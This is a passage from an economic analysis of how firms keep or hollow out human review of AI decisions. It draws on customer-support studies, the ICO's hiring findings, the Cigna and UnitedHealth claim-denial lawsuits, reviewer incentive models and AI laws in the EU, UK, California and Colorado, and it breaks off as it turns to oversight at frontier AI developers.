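A firm can also use AI to help its support staff while leaving them in control of every reply. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a large software company that did this in 2020 and 2021. Its support agents, about 5,200 people, many of them in the Philippines, helped small businesses by chat. An AI system based on an early OpenAI language model read each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Agents followed the suggestions a little under 40% of the time.

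The company gave agents access to the tool at different times, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Access raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average (the 14% reported in Fortune comes from the 2023 version of the study). Newer and less skilled agents improved by about 30% and also gave better answers. The most experienced worked slightly faster, but the quality of their answers fell a little. Customers were less likely to ask for a manager, and fewer new agents quit.

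This is strong evidence that AI and human agents can work well together. It does not show that the combination is better than software alone, because no customers in the study dealt only with the software. In the earlier example, solving 15% more problems per hour would cut the cost of a conversation with a person from $6 to about $5.22, compared with $2 for a bot on its own. Keeping the person is worthwhile only if it avoids more than about $3.22 of errors and lost business per conversation, which is likely for a disputed payment but unlikely for a question about opening hours.

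Today's systems are also far better than the one in the study, which could strengthen the case for keeping human agents or for removing them. Better suggestions help an agent work faster, but they also leave fewer errors for the agent to catch. The study covers a single large company, so it can't be used to compare large and small firms.

### Call-centre jobs

Call-centre employment has fallen only slightly, though it would have fallen much further if most firms had cut support staff as deeply as Salesforce. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, estimates that global call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It did not fall year on year at any point between 2009 and 2024, but has now done so for eight quarters in a row, and the latest drop was the steepest.

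The timing fits the spread of AI chatbots but does not prove that they caused the decline. The decline began in rich countries, and some of the work may have moved elsewhere. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that employment in the Philippine outsourcing industry is still growing, with about 1.9 million workers in 2025, including those in information technology. AI may even encourage the move. Emma Harrington, an economist quoted by Fortune, suggests that firms can trade labour between countries more easily when AI helps with language.

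The large outsourcing companies expect further savings. According to Revelio Labs, TP is aiming for €150–170 million a year from AI and other cost cuts, and the head of TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. These companies compete for contracts, so rivals could underbid one that kept people on simple calls. They would then face competitive pressure to automate even where the client's own customers had no plans to leave.

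Payroll data could distort comparisons of large and small firms, because an outsourced agent who answers calls for a small shop appears on the payroll of a large outsourcing company. Klarna's own headcount fell from 7,000 to 3,000, CX Dive reports, but Siemiatkowski says the support agents whom the assistant replaced worked for other companies, so that fall would not include them.

### Are large firms first, or only easier to see?

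Most of the best-known cases of support automation come from large firms, but this would be likely even if small firms had automated first. Suppose 1,000 large firms and a million small ones use support bots, and 1% of each group has an embarrassing failure. If journalists report every failure at a large firm and one in a thousand at a small one, readers will see ten stories about each group, although small firms had a thousand times as many failures. Large firms also advertise their own automation, as Klarna did before its stock market listing and Salesforce did to sell Agentforce, while a small shop that lets a bot handle refunds has little reason to publicize it.

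Small firms have at least one strong reason to automate support early. Keeping one person available day and night takes between four and five full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours. A large firm can keep those employees busy, but a small shop that gets ten messages a night would pay them mostly to wait. Its realistic choice is between a bot and no reply until morning. If the bot can grant or refuse refunds on its own, the shop will be automating decisions at night without dismissing anyone.

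The software no longer requires a large upfront payment either. CX Today reports that Salesforce charges $2 for each problem its help agent resolves, and nothing if the customer asks for a person or leaves bad feedback. A shop with 300 conversations a month would pay at most $600. In June 2026 Salesforce agreed to buy Fin, another maker of support agents, for about $3.6 billion, and said it would offer Fin's technology to companies of every size (Salesforce, 2026). The shop would still have to write down its policies clearly enough for the software to follow, which may take the owner a few evenings. A large firm with thousands of products and rules in many countries could need months.

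Large firms have more cases to learn from, as they do in lending and moderation. A shop with 300 conversations a month would pass three to a person at Salesforce's 1% rate, and might never learn that it should have passed on fifteen.

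## Reviewers who remain while the review shrinks

A firm can lose its human review without dismissing any reviewers. Jake Moffatt reached an Air Canada employee who did not change the outcome, and the Citigroup trader clicked past the warnings. Both are examples of *nominal review*, in which review is formally required but the person rarely examines the case or changes the result. Nominal review is harder to spot than a layoff, because staff numbers stay the same and every decision still has someone's name on it.

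### Too little time to disagree

Suppose Old Bank's loan officers check three files an hour, at a cost of $20 a file, and catch 80% of the software's errors. A manager then raises the quota to thirty files an hour. Two minutes per file is enough to read the credit score but not the bank statements, so the officers now catch 10% of errors, at $2 a file.

If an error costs $5,000, the careful review paid for itself when the chance of error was above 0.5%, and the quick review pays for itself above 0.4%. A manager who looked only at value for money would see nothing wrong, but the officers now miss nine errors in ten, up from one in five.

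Reviewers defer to software even when they have enough time. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) traces much of this deference to incentives rather than human nature. In its model, people accept the AI's answer when thinking is hard and the reward for being right is small, even where their own judgment would have been better. Adjusting the rewards to the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but people completed fewer tasks, which a manager with a quota would probably notice before the improvement.

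How much reviewers defer to the software also depends on how good they think it is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that workers' misjudgments of an AI system's ability help determine whether a better system leads to better results. If a loan officer thinks the software is wrong once in a thousand cases when it is wrong once in a hundred, checking will seem a tenth as useful as it is.

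Over time, reviewers may lose the skill to disagree. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models workers who learn from a case only when the AI fails and they have to work out why, and who lose skill on every case they leave to the AI. Let π be the AI's failure rate, φ the skill gained from working through a failure, and γ the skill lost on a case left to the AI. To keep their skill constant, people must work on a share of cases equal to

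h = γ / (φπ + γ).

If one AI failure teaches people ten times as much as one unworked case erodes, the share of cases they must work themselves to keep their skill is 67% when the AI fails in 5% of cases and 99% when it fails in 0.1%. In the paper's radiology example, doctors would have to read more than nine scans in ten without decisive help from the AI. The required share is lower if people also learn from checking correct answers, but it still rises as the AI improves unless correct answers teach as much as failures do. A firm that met this requirement would save very little labour, so a firm that buys reliable AI will probably let its workers lose the skill.

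### What it costs to keep a reviewer alert

Checking also has to be worth the reviewer's effort, and a bonus paid only for caught errors has to grow as the software improves, as in the earlier example where it rose from $2,500 to $25,000. Let *e* now stand for what it costs a reviewer to check one case properly, in effort and boredom, rather than the added cost of errors. If the software is wrong with probability *p* and the reviewer catches every error, the bonus *b* must satisfy

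b ≥ e / p.

| Software's error rate | Smallest sufficient bonus | If checking a case costs the reviewer $2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20*e* | $40 |
| 1% | 100*e* | $200 |
| 0.1% | 1,000*e* | $2,000 |

The firm pays the $2,000 bonus in only one case out of a thousand, so it averages $2 a case, the same as in the other rows.

However, a firm can pay this way only if it knows when a reviewer has caught an error. If it can see whether the final result was right but not whether the reviewer or the software got it right, it has to pay for every correct result. At an error rate of 0.1%, checking everything raises a reviewer's share of correct results by only 0.1 percentage points. To make that worth $2 of effort per case, the firm has to pay the reviewer $2,000 for each correct result, and practically every case is correct. At an error rate of 5%, it would pay $40 a case.

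The earlier finding that careful oversight becomes prohibitively expensive comes from *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), in which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School model this kind of problem. In their model, the payments needed to keep people from relying on the AI double each time its error rate halves. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more generally that random spot checks, comparisons between reviewers and bonuses for a perfect month all fail in the same way if pay depends only on whether results are correct. More elaborate schemes may slow the growth in pay, but none can stop it. The model does not allow fines, and few people would take a job that fined them $2,000 for one missed error.

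According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the firms Bastani and Cachon study may delay using the AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Firms that require a person in the process without changing how they pay that person may end up with only the appearance of control.

Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant errors by deliberately showing the reviewer a wrong answer in, say, 2% of cases, and pay a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. If checking a case takes $2 of effort, a $100 bonus is enough to make checking worthwhile, however rarely the software makes mistakes. The firm can invent the errors or reuse old ones that staff have already corrected, which are harder to recognise as tests. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only in simulations that assume reviewers respond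 rationally to pay. An insurer that used it on real claims would have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient.

The required bonus, e/p, does not depend on the number of rivals or decisions, so a large firm and a small one with the same software need the same bonus. But size may still matter because the reviewer in a small firm is often the owner. If an error costs $5,000 and the software makes an error in one of every thousand cases, an owner who catches every error saves an average of $5 per case checked, which justifies $2 of effort. An employee of a large firm saves the employer the same $5 but gets none of it without a bonus. Large firms may therefore be more prone to nominal review even without competition.

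### Employers who thought a person was deciding

The best regulatory evidence of nominal review comes from recruitment. More than 30 employers voluntarily described their use of automated hiring tools for the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* between March 2025 and January 2026. (Pannone Corporate's *Making automated decisions during recruitment* gives the number as 37.) The ICO concluded that many employers using these tools were probably making solely automated decisions.

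According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most of the employers believed their decisions were not solely automated. They generally required hiring managers to look at each candidate's score and choose by hand who went through to the next stage. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

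Within one hiring round, successful candidates may get human review while rejected ones do not. An employer soon discovers a bad hire but rarely learns that it rejected a good candidate. Small banks similarly automated refusals before approvals.

These findings come from conversations and documents that employers volunteered, not from an audit, and the ICO did not examine what happened to candidates. An employer that knew it was breaking the rules would have been less likely to take part, so the problem may be more common than it was in this sample. Some employers don't claim to have a person involved. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they had fully automated rejections.

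The ICO does not compare large employers with small ones. It planned to scrutinise major employers, so the sample probably contains few small firms. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that employers mainly used the tools for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduates and others with short CVs. One company, for example, gets about 10,000 applications for 100 places.

At five minutes each, reading those applications would take about 830 hours, or a little over eight hours per place. A café that gets 100 applications for one job has just as much to read per hire. The large employer's volume makes it worth buying software, but it doesn't increase the time careful reading takes for each job filled.

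The law now makes employers either provide meaningful review for every candidate or admit that their decisions are automated and add safeguards. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) predicts that many will choose the second option, because the standard for meaningful review is high, especially for employers with many applications. If they do, surveys may show a sudden rise in automated decisions at large employers, even though managers there are reading no fewer applications than before.

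### Cigna's bulk denials

A reviewer who catches an error can cost a health insurer money. Suppose software wrongly denies a $500 claim that the insurer would have paid from its own funds. If one patient in twenty appeals and wins, and each appeal costs $100 to handle, the denial saves the insurer $500 and costs it an average of $30. A reviewer who corrects the mistake therefore costs the insurer $470, plus pay for the time spent reading the file. The insurer may keep reviewers because regulators or customers expect them, but it has no immediate financial reason to want close review.

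Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to flag claims whose treatment did not match an accepted diagnosis. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors could reject flagged claims without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. Courthouse News, citing ProPublica, reports that one doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month.

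Doctors need 100 hours to review 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each. At five minutes each, they would need 25,000 hours, enough to occupy 78 full-time doctors for the two months. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, the 1.2-second reviews cost $15,000 and the five-minute reviews would cost $3.75 million. Dismissing the doctors would have saved only another $15,000, so an insurer can save almost as much as it would by removing review and still have a doctor approve every denial.

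The average probably doesn't mean that anyone looked at each claim for a second. The plaintiffs who sued Cigna allege in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) that doctors signed off on denials in batches, although Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that ProPublica and the plaintiffs' law firm drew the same conclusion from the speed of the denials.

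Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it. It also said it uses the system only after patients have been treated, so nobody is denied care. A patient whose claim is rejected may still get an unexpected bill.

The courts have not decided who is right. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case continue but found that none of the plaintiffs had adequately supported their claims for denied benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The judge also dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their cases. By August 2026 the case had two named plaintiffs, and both sides were still gathering evidence. They asked for more time in their *Joint Stipulation* (2026).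 Under the existing schedule, arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action would end in February 2027.

### UnitedHealth's predicted stays

In the dispute over UnitedHealth, the reviewers may have had time to read the file but also a reason to follow the software. UnitedHealth is the largest provider of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the American government's health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which compares a patient leaving hospital with records of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need.

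Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026), Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, describes the case Lokken's estate brought in 2023. He also describes internal documents with a 2023 target that required staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days or risk discipline.

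For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had almost no room to depart from the prediction. If it applied to the average across patients, they could extend one patient's stay only by shortening someone else's. In either case, an employee could examine every file carefully and still have a strong reason to follow the software.

UnitedHealth disputes this account. It has described the tool as merely "a guide" (InsuranceNewsNet, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that qualified doctors decide what is medically necessary and that nH Predict is not used to deny coverage (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). Optum's statement could be true even if the target existed, because a doctor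 may make the formal decision after other staff have recommended ending a patient's care on the predicted date.

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" also comes from the lawsuit. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is probably well below 90%.

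Broader figures that Potter cites suggest wrongful denials are still common. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests to approve care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded, so insurers reversed roughly one denial in ten. These figures don't separate software's mistakes from people's.

In October 2024 a US Senate subcommittee published an investigation of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS. According to Becker's, it found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing supports the plaintiffs, but an insurer could also raise its denial rate by telling doctors to apply stricter standards to files they read in full.

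Better evidence may come from the lawsuit. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce performance evaluations and pay records for the staff and doctors involved, which could show whether it rewarded people for agreeing with the software. The judge also ordered it to produce documents on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, which could show whether pressure from rivals influenced the purchase. NaviHealth also served Humana, a competitor that faces a similar lawsuit, so UnitedHealth's advantage cannot have come simply from being the only insurer with the tool.

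The plaintiffs also argue, in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), that UnitedHealth's members overpaid for insurance that promised a proper claims review. They say members would have paid less had they known that nH Predict would replace that review. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with regulators. The plaintiffs objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier.

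If the plaintiffs are right, nominal review also makes competition less able to protect real review, because customers cannot tell whether an insurer's doctors read each file or only sign it.

The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

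### Counting reviewers at large and small firms

Nominal review could make large firms seem to have kept more human review than they have. For example, a large insurer might have a doctor sign every denial, partly because regulators watch it closely, even though its doctors rarely open a file. A small insurer might openly let software deny claims and have a person examine the denials that patients appeal.

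| | Large insurer | Small insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Denials a year | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Denials that a person signs | 1,000,000 (100%) | 500 (5%) |
| Denials that a person examines at any stage | 20,000 (2%) | 500 (5%) |

Researchers who checked whether a person approves each denial would find that only the small insurer had removed human review, but if they counted the files people examined, they would find that the large insurer had removed more.

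If large firms generally behave like this one, existing figures understate how much review they have removed, and the gap between large and small banks in lending is wider than the FDIC's survey found. But the evidence doesn't show that review in name only is more common at large firms. As in customer service, failures at large firms are easier to see, because class actions need many affected customers and the Senate subcommittee chose the three largest insurers. No regulator appears to publish figures on human review at insurers by company size.

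Counting how often reviewers change a decision only partly shows how well they are reviewing. Suppose reviewers at two firms each overrule the software in one case out of a thousand. At one firm, the software is wrong in one case out of a thousand, and the reviewers catch every error. At the other, it is wrong in 50 cases out of a thousand, and the reviewers catch one of the 50. To tell the firms apart, a researcher would need to know how long reviewers spend on each case, or how many planted errors they find.

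## How liability and law treat large and small firms

Liability law can give a firm a reason to keep human review by making it pay for the harm its mistakes do to customers, though a court can't collect more than the firm has.

### Firms that cannot pay

Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it can't pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a firm treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets, and so takes too little care.

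Suppose a firm's software has a 2% chance each year of doing $100 million of harm to customers, and human review costing $0.5 million a year would cut that chance to 1%. Review would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year, which is more than it costs. A firm that could pay for the full harm would save $1 million a year in expected liability, so it pays for review. A firm with $5 million in assets can't lose more than that, so review would save it only $50,000 a year and it chooses not to pay for it.

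More generally, let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of harm, *H* the size of the harm and *A* the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x)H.

If *A* is less than *H*, a firm that is liable for all the harm it causes and is indifferent to risk will instead minimise

x + p(x)A.

Each reduction in the probability of harm is worth less to the firm than to society, so the firm stops spending too soon. In the example, review is worth its cost to any firm with more than $50 million in assets, including many that couldn't cover the full $100 million.

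The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it took less care than it should have. If proper care requires review, a firm that adds it avoids liability entirely instead of halving the chance of it. Review then saves more than it costs for any firm with more than $25 million. The firm with $5 million would save $100,000, which is still less than the cost of review.

The relevant factor here is a firm's assets relative to the harm it can do, not its size as such. New Lender might be able to pay for its bad year, with 200 wrong decisions and $1 million of losses. But cheap software makes it easier to start a one-person lender that handles a million applications. With the same fault, that lender would make 10,000 wrong decisions and do $50 million of harm, probably far more than its owner could pay.

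Large firms can also put a risky activity into a small subsidiary with few assets. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) estimated that efforts to avoid liability raised the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. The paper studied physical hazards, and it is unknown whether firms do the same with software.

Insurance could close the gap, but the firm with $5 million has little reason to buy it. Full cover at a fair price costs $2 million a year. Without cover, the firm expects to lose $100,000 a year, so 95% of the premium would pay for losses it would not otherwise bear.

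Insurance also encourages human review less effectively than it encourages many other precautions. Shavell points out that insurers can reward care they can verify cheaply, such as installing a safety device, but that being insured weakens the incentive to take care the insurer can't see. An insurer can easily check that a lender employs reviewers, but it is much harder to check that they read the files.

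Governments can require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that either requirement can improve firms' behaviour but may also keep out some firms with few assets whose business would have been worthwhile.

### Reputation and supervision

Reputation can restrain a firm even when nobody sues. Suppose the damage to its reputation from the $100 million failure would also cost a large firm $200 million in future profit, and a small firm $2 million. Cutting the probability of the failure by one percentage point is then worth another $2 million to the large firm and $20,000 to the small one. This is a reason to expect large firms to keep human review longer.

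But a firm's concern for its reputation mainly protects the people whose business it wants. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, found that American companies caught misreporting their accounts lost more than 7.5 times as much through damaged reputations as through legal penalties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found almost no reputational loss among companies that broke environmental laws. Misreporting harms investors, whose money the company needs, while pollution mostly harms outsiders. Rejected job applicants are more like those outsiders than like investors. Both studies covered companies with traded shares, so they can't show whether small firms risk smaller reputational losses.

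Regulators also watch large firms more closely. The European Commission itself supervises the very large online platforms, and the ICO planned to scrutinise major employers first. A regulator with few staff protects more people by checking a firm that makes 400,000 decisions than one that makes 20,000.

### Fines, lawsuits and lobbying

Fines are often tiny next to a large firm's revenue. British regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.7 million for the mistyped order, about a tenth of 1% of the bank's annual revenue. But deterrence depends more on how the fine compares with what the firm saves by breaking the rule. On ProPublica's figures, five-minute reviews would have cost Cigna about $22 million a year more than 1.2-second ones. If a regulator caught one such insurer in four each year, the fine would have to exceed about $90 million to make the shortcut unprofitable.

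Large firms can also afford to challenge the rules in court. In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. Businesses objected, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The state's attorney general agreed to a pause, and a federal court barred enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). In May the state replaced the law with a narrower one. The court's order also covers the new law, and enforcement was still on hold in October (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

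Lobbying continued over the detailed rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups pressed the attorney general to revisit his draft. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on the Chamber's behalf that this promise would not bind future decisions.

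Few small firms could have paid for xAI's lawsuit, but all of them benefit from the pause. This kind of influence weakens a rule for everyone, so by itself it doesn't explain why large firms would remove review before small ones. It would if large firms won exemptions that only they could use, or if they could afford to fight individual cases that small firms would settle.

### Whom the rules cover

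The table compares general rules on human review. It leaves out the market access rule for brokers and the state laws on frontier AI developers.

| Rule | What it requires | Firms covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | No solely automated decisions with serious effects, apart from exceptions | All sizes | In force |
| UK data protection law | Human intervention on request after such a decision | All sizes | In force since February 2026 |
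| EU Digital Services Act | Software alone may not decide users' complaints about moderation | Online platforms, except those with under 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets | In force |
| EU AI Act | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems | All sizes | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Spain's customer service law | Customers can ask for a person | At least 250 employees or over €50 million in turnover; essential services generally at any size | Firms have until late December 2026 to adapt |
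| California's health insurance law | A doctor or other qualified professional must decide what is medically necessary | State-regulated health insurers of all sizes | In force since January 2025 |
| California's privacy rules | A way to opt out of automation, or an appeal to a person | Firms above any of three thresholds | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's law | Human review on request after an unfavourable decision, where "commercially reasonable" | All sizes | Starts 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold as of October |

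Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, but a firm may make them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention. The UK's 2025 changes extended roughly this approach to most decisions, but kept tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records.

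Article 22 can also reach a large firm that supplies small ones. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A small lender that relies heavily on an agency's score can thus create duties for the agency. In *Should we ban automated decisions?*, Adams-Prassl (2025) thinks the ruling added to the confusion about when Article 22 applies, and would replace the general ban with rules for particular decisions. The EU's Platform Work Directive already has such a rule, which requires a human being to make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone who works through a digital platform.

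The AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Firms that use these systems must assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority, but a person doesn't have to check every case. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Small firms have the same oversight duties as large ones but face lower maximum fines. The limit is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. A small firm with €10 million in turnover could be fined at most €300,000, and a large one with €50 billion at most €1.5 billion.

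California's health insurance law is the strictest in the table because it bars software from denying care on medical grounds. But it doesn't govern the many employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, or Medicare Advantage, the federal programme in the UnitedHealth dispute.

### Colorado's flexible standard

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) has one of the most detailed definitions of human review. The reviewer must be trained for the task, consider the primary evidence and have the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's output and must not "default" to it. Neither the Citigroup trader's click nor a 1.2-second denial would meet this definition.

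Exclusions make the law much narrower than the definition might suggest. It doesn't cover content moderation or the sorting of customer service requests. It treats insurers as compliant if they fall under the state's separate rules on insurance algorithms, and it largely exempts health insurers and hospitals. Of the industries examined so far, it mainly covers lending.

In Colorado, a firm's size can affect whether it owes a human review, because the law requires review only where it is "commercially reasonable". Draft rules that the Colorado Department of Law (2026) issued in August and revised in October listed seven factors for deciding this, including the firm's "size and capacity", the harm, whether the firm could reverse it, and the cost of the review. The draft presumed that review was reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, such as housing.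 In every case, the firm had to prove that review was not commercially reasonable.

A small landlord would therefore probably have to review a refusal to renew a tenant's lease, while a small shop might avoid a full review of a refused store card application. This fits the case-level rule, in which a reviewer's value depends mainly on the stakes. The drawback is that neither business would know in advance how much its size counts.

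Enforcement may be light. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. Consumers can't sue under the law, and until 2030 firms generally get 60 days to fix a violation before the state can act. A small firm that ignored the rules would be unlikely to attract attention.

### What a size threshold does

A size threshold places duties on the firms that make most of the decisions. Suppose a market has ten lenders of Old Bank's size and 100 of New Lender's size. Together they make 6 million decisions a year. A rule for lenders with at least 100,000 applications covers 9% of the firms but 67% of the decisions, and the regulator has to watch ten lenders instead of 110.

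The threshold also lets small firms compete without paying for review. If large lenders must review a tenth of their applications at $20 per review, the rule costs them an average of $2 per application. Exempt lenders can charge less or decide faster. If 15% of the large lenders' applicants move to exempt lenders, the share of decisions under the rule falls from 67% to 57%.

Where the law lets small firms, but not large ones, decide without human review, small firms would tend to go without it first. Competition from them might then lead large firms to keep human review in name only. A survey could therefore find more automatic decisions at small firms, even though large firms had a stronger reason to automate because of their scale.

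The effect of a size threshold depends on what it counts. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, California's privacy rules apply to a firm that has more than about $28 million in revenue, processes the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns over half its revenue by selling or sharing data. The second test can cover a firm with very few employees. A threshold that counts staff can instead exempt a firm that automates. A Spanish retailer with 260 employees, €40 million in turnover and few assets must let customers reach a person. If it replaces 15 support staff with a bot, it has 245 employees and may no longer have to.

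### Whether the rules change behaviour

Employers' response to the GDPR is discouraging. Official guidance has long warned that a firm can't avoid Article 22, which restricts solely automated decisions, by "fabricating human involvement". Yet the ICO found that many British employers whose managers barely looked at low-scoring candidates believed they were complying.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits, not human review, and it applies only to hiring software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. A firm can therefore put itself outside the law by deciding that its managers keep enough discretion. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits at 18 of them. Outsiders couldn't tell whether each of the other 373 didn't use such software, ignored the law, or had decided that its managers' discretion exempted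 it.

California's privacy rules create a similar choice. They apply only when software makes a decision without human involvement, so a firm can avoid them by adding a reviewer who meets the state's standard. Firms have an incentive to make that review more than nominal only if the regulator checks it.

Colorado's law can apply even when a person makes the decision. The October draft created a presumption that software had influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and reached a consistent result. Crenshaw argues that this removes the incentive to review, because the presumption also covers a careful person who independently agrees with accurate software. The objection has some force, but the draft let firms rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information. Without any presumption, a firm could claim that its reviewers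 exercised independent judgment even if they approved whatever the software recommended.

The best evidence about firms staying below thresholds comes from labour law. Many French labour laws start to apply at 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found unusually many firms just below that size and estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. A single duty to review decisions would cost most firms much less, so fewer would stay small to avoid it. Most of the review rules in the table have not been in force long enough for a comparable study.

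### Exempting small firms

The argument for exempting small firms is partly about fixed costs. Colorado's August draft required training for reviewers, written reasons, detailed records and, where feasible, a reviewer who neither made the original decision nor worked under the person who did. A lender with three employees might have nobody suitable. If compliance costs $50,000 a year, that is about 13 cents per application at Old Bank and $2.50 at New Lender. A uniform rule could therefore protect large lenders from new rivals. Small firms also make fewer decisions, and their customers may find it easier to reach the owner.

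A wrongful refusal harms a loan applicant just as much when the lender is small. A small lender is also less likely to be able to pay for the harm, has less reputation to lose and attracts less attention from regulators. Liability is weakest at firms with few assets, which is a reason to rely more on direct rules for them. Exempting small lenders could also leave out many decisions made by one system. For example, if fifty small lenders rented the same model, a rule that applied only to lenders with at least 100,000 applications would not cover any of them.

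Review on request is also cheap for a firm with few customers, but the paperwork is expensive. If New Lender refuses 6,000 applications a year and 3% of those applicants ask for a review, reviewing the 180 cases costs $3,600.

Colorado's 2024 law, which never took effect, would have spared many firms with fewer than 50 employees from writing risk programmes and impact assessments, but still given their customers an appeal to a person where technically feasible. The National Law Review notes that the law's replacement has no small business exemption. The replacement also drops the risk programmes for everyone. But if the final rules keep size as a factor in what is commercially reasonable, a small firm may be able to avoid human review.

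## What this implies for companies that build and deploy frontier AI

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. People can check what these models do at three points. Managers decide whether a new model is safe enough to release, employees approve the work of the AI agents that now write much of the company's code, and the firms and people who use the model approve the actions it takes for them.

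| Checkpoint | How often a decision comes up | What pushes people out |
|---|---|---|
| Before a model's release | A few times a year | The cost of delay, which close rivals increase |
| Agents' work inside the developer | All day long | Volume and speed |
| Agents' work for users | Dozens or hundreds of times a day per user | Habit, because nearly every request is harmless |

People rather than software decide on a release, but they rely increasingly on evidence from automated tests. Anthropic expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the analysis.

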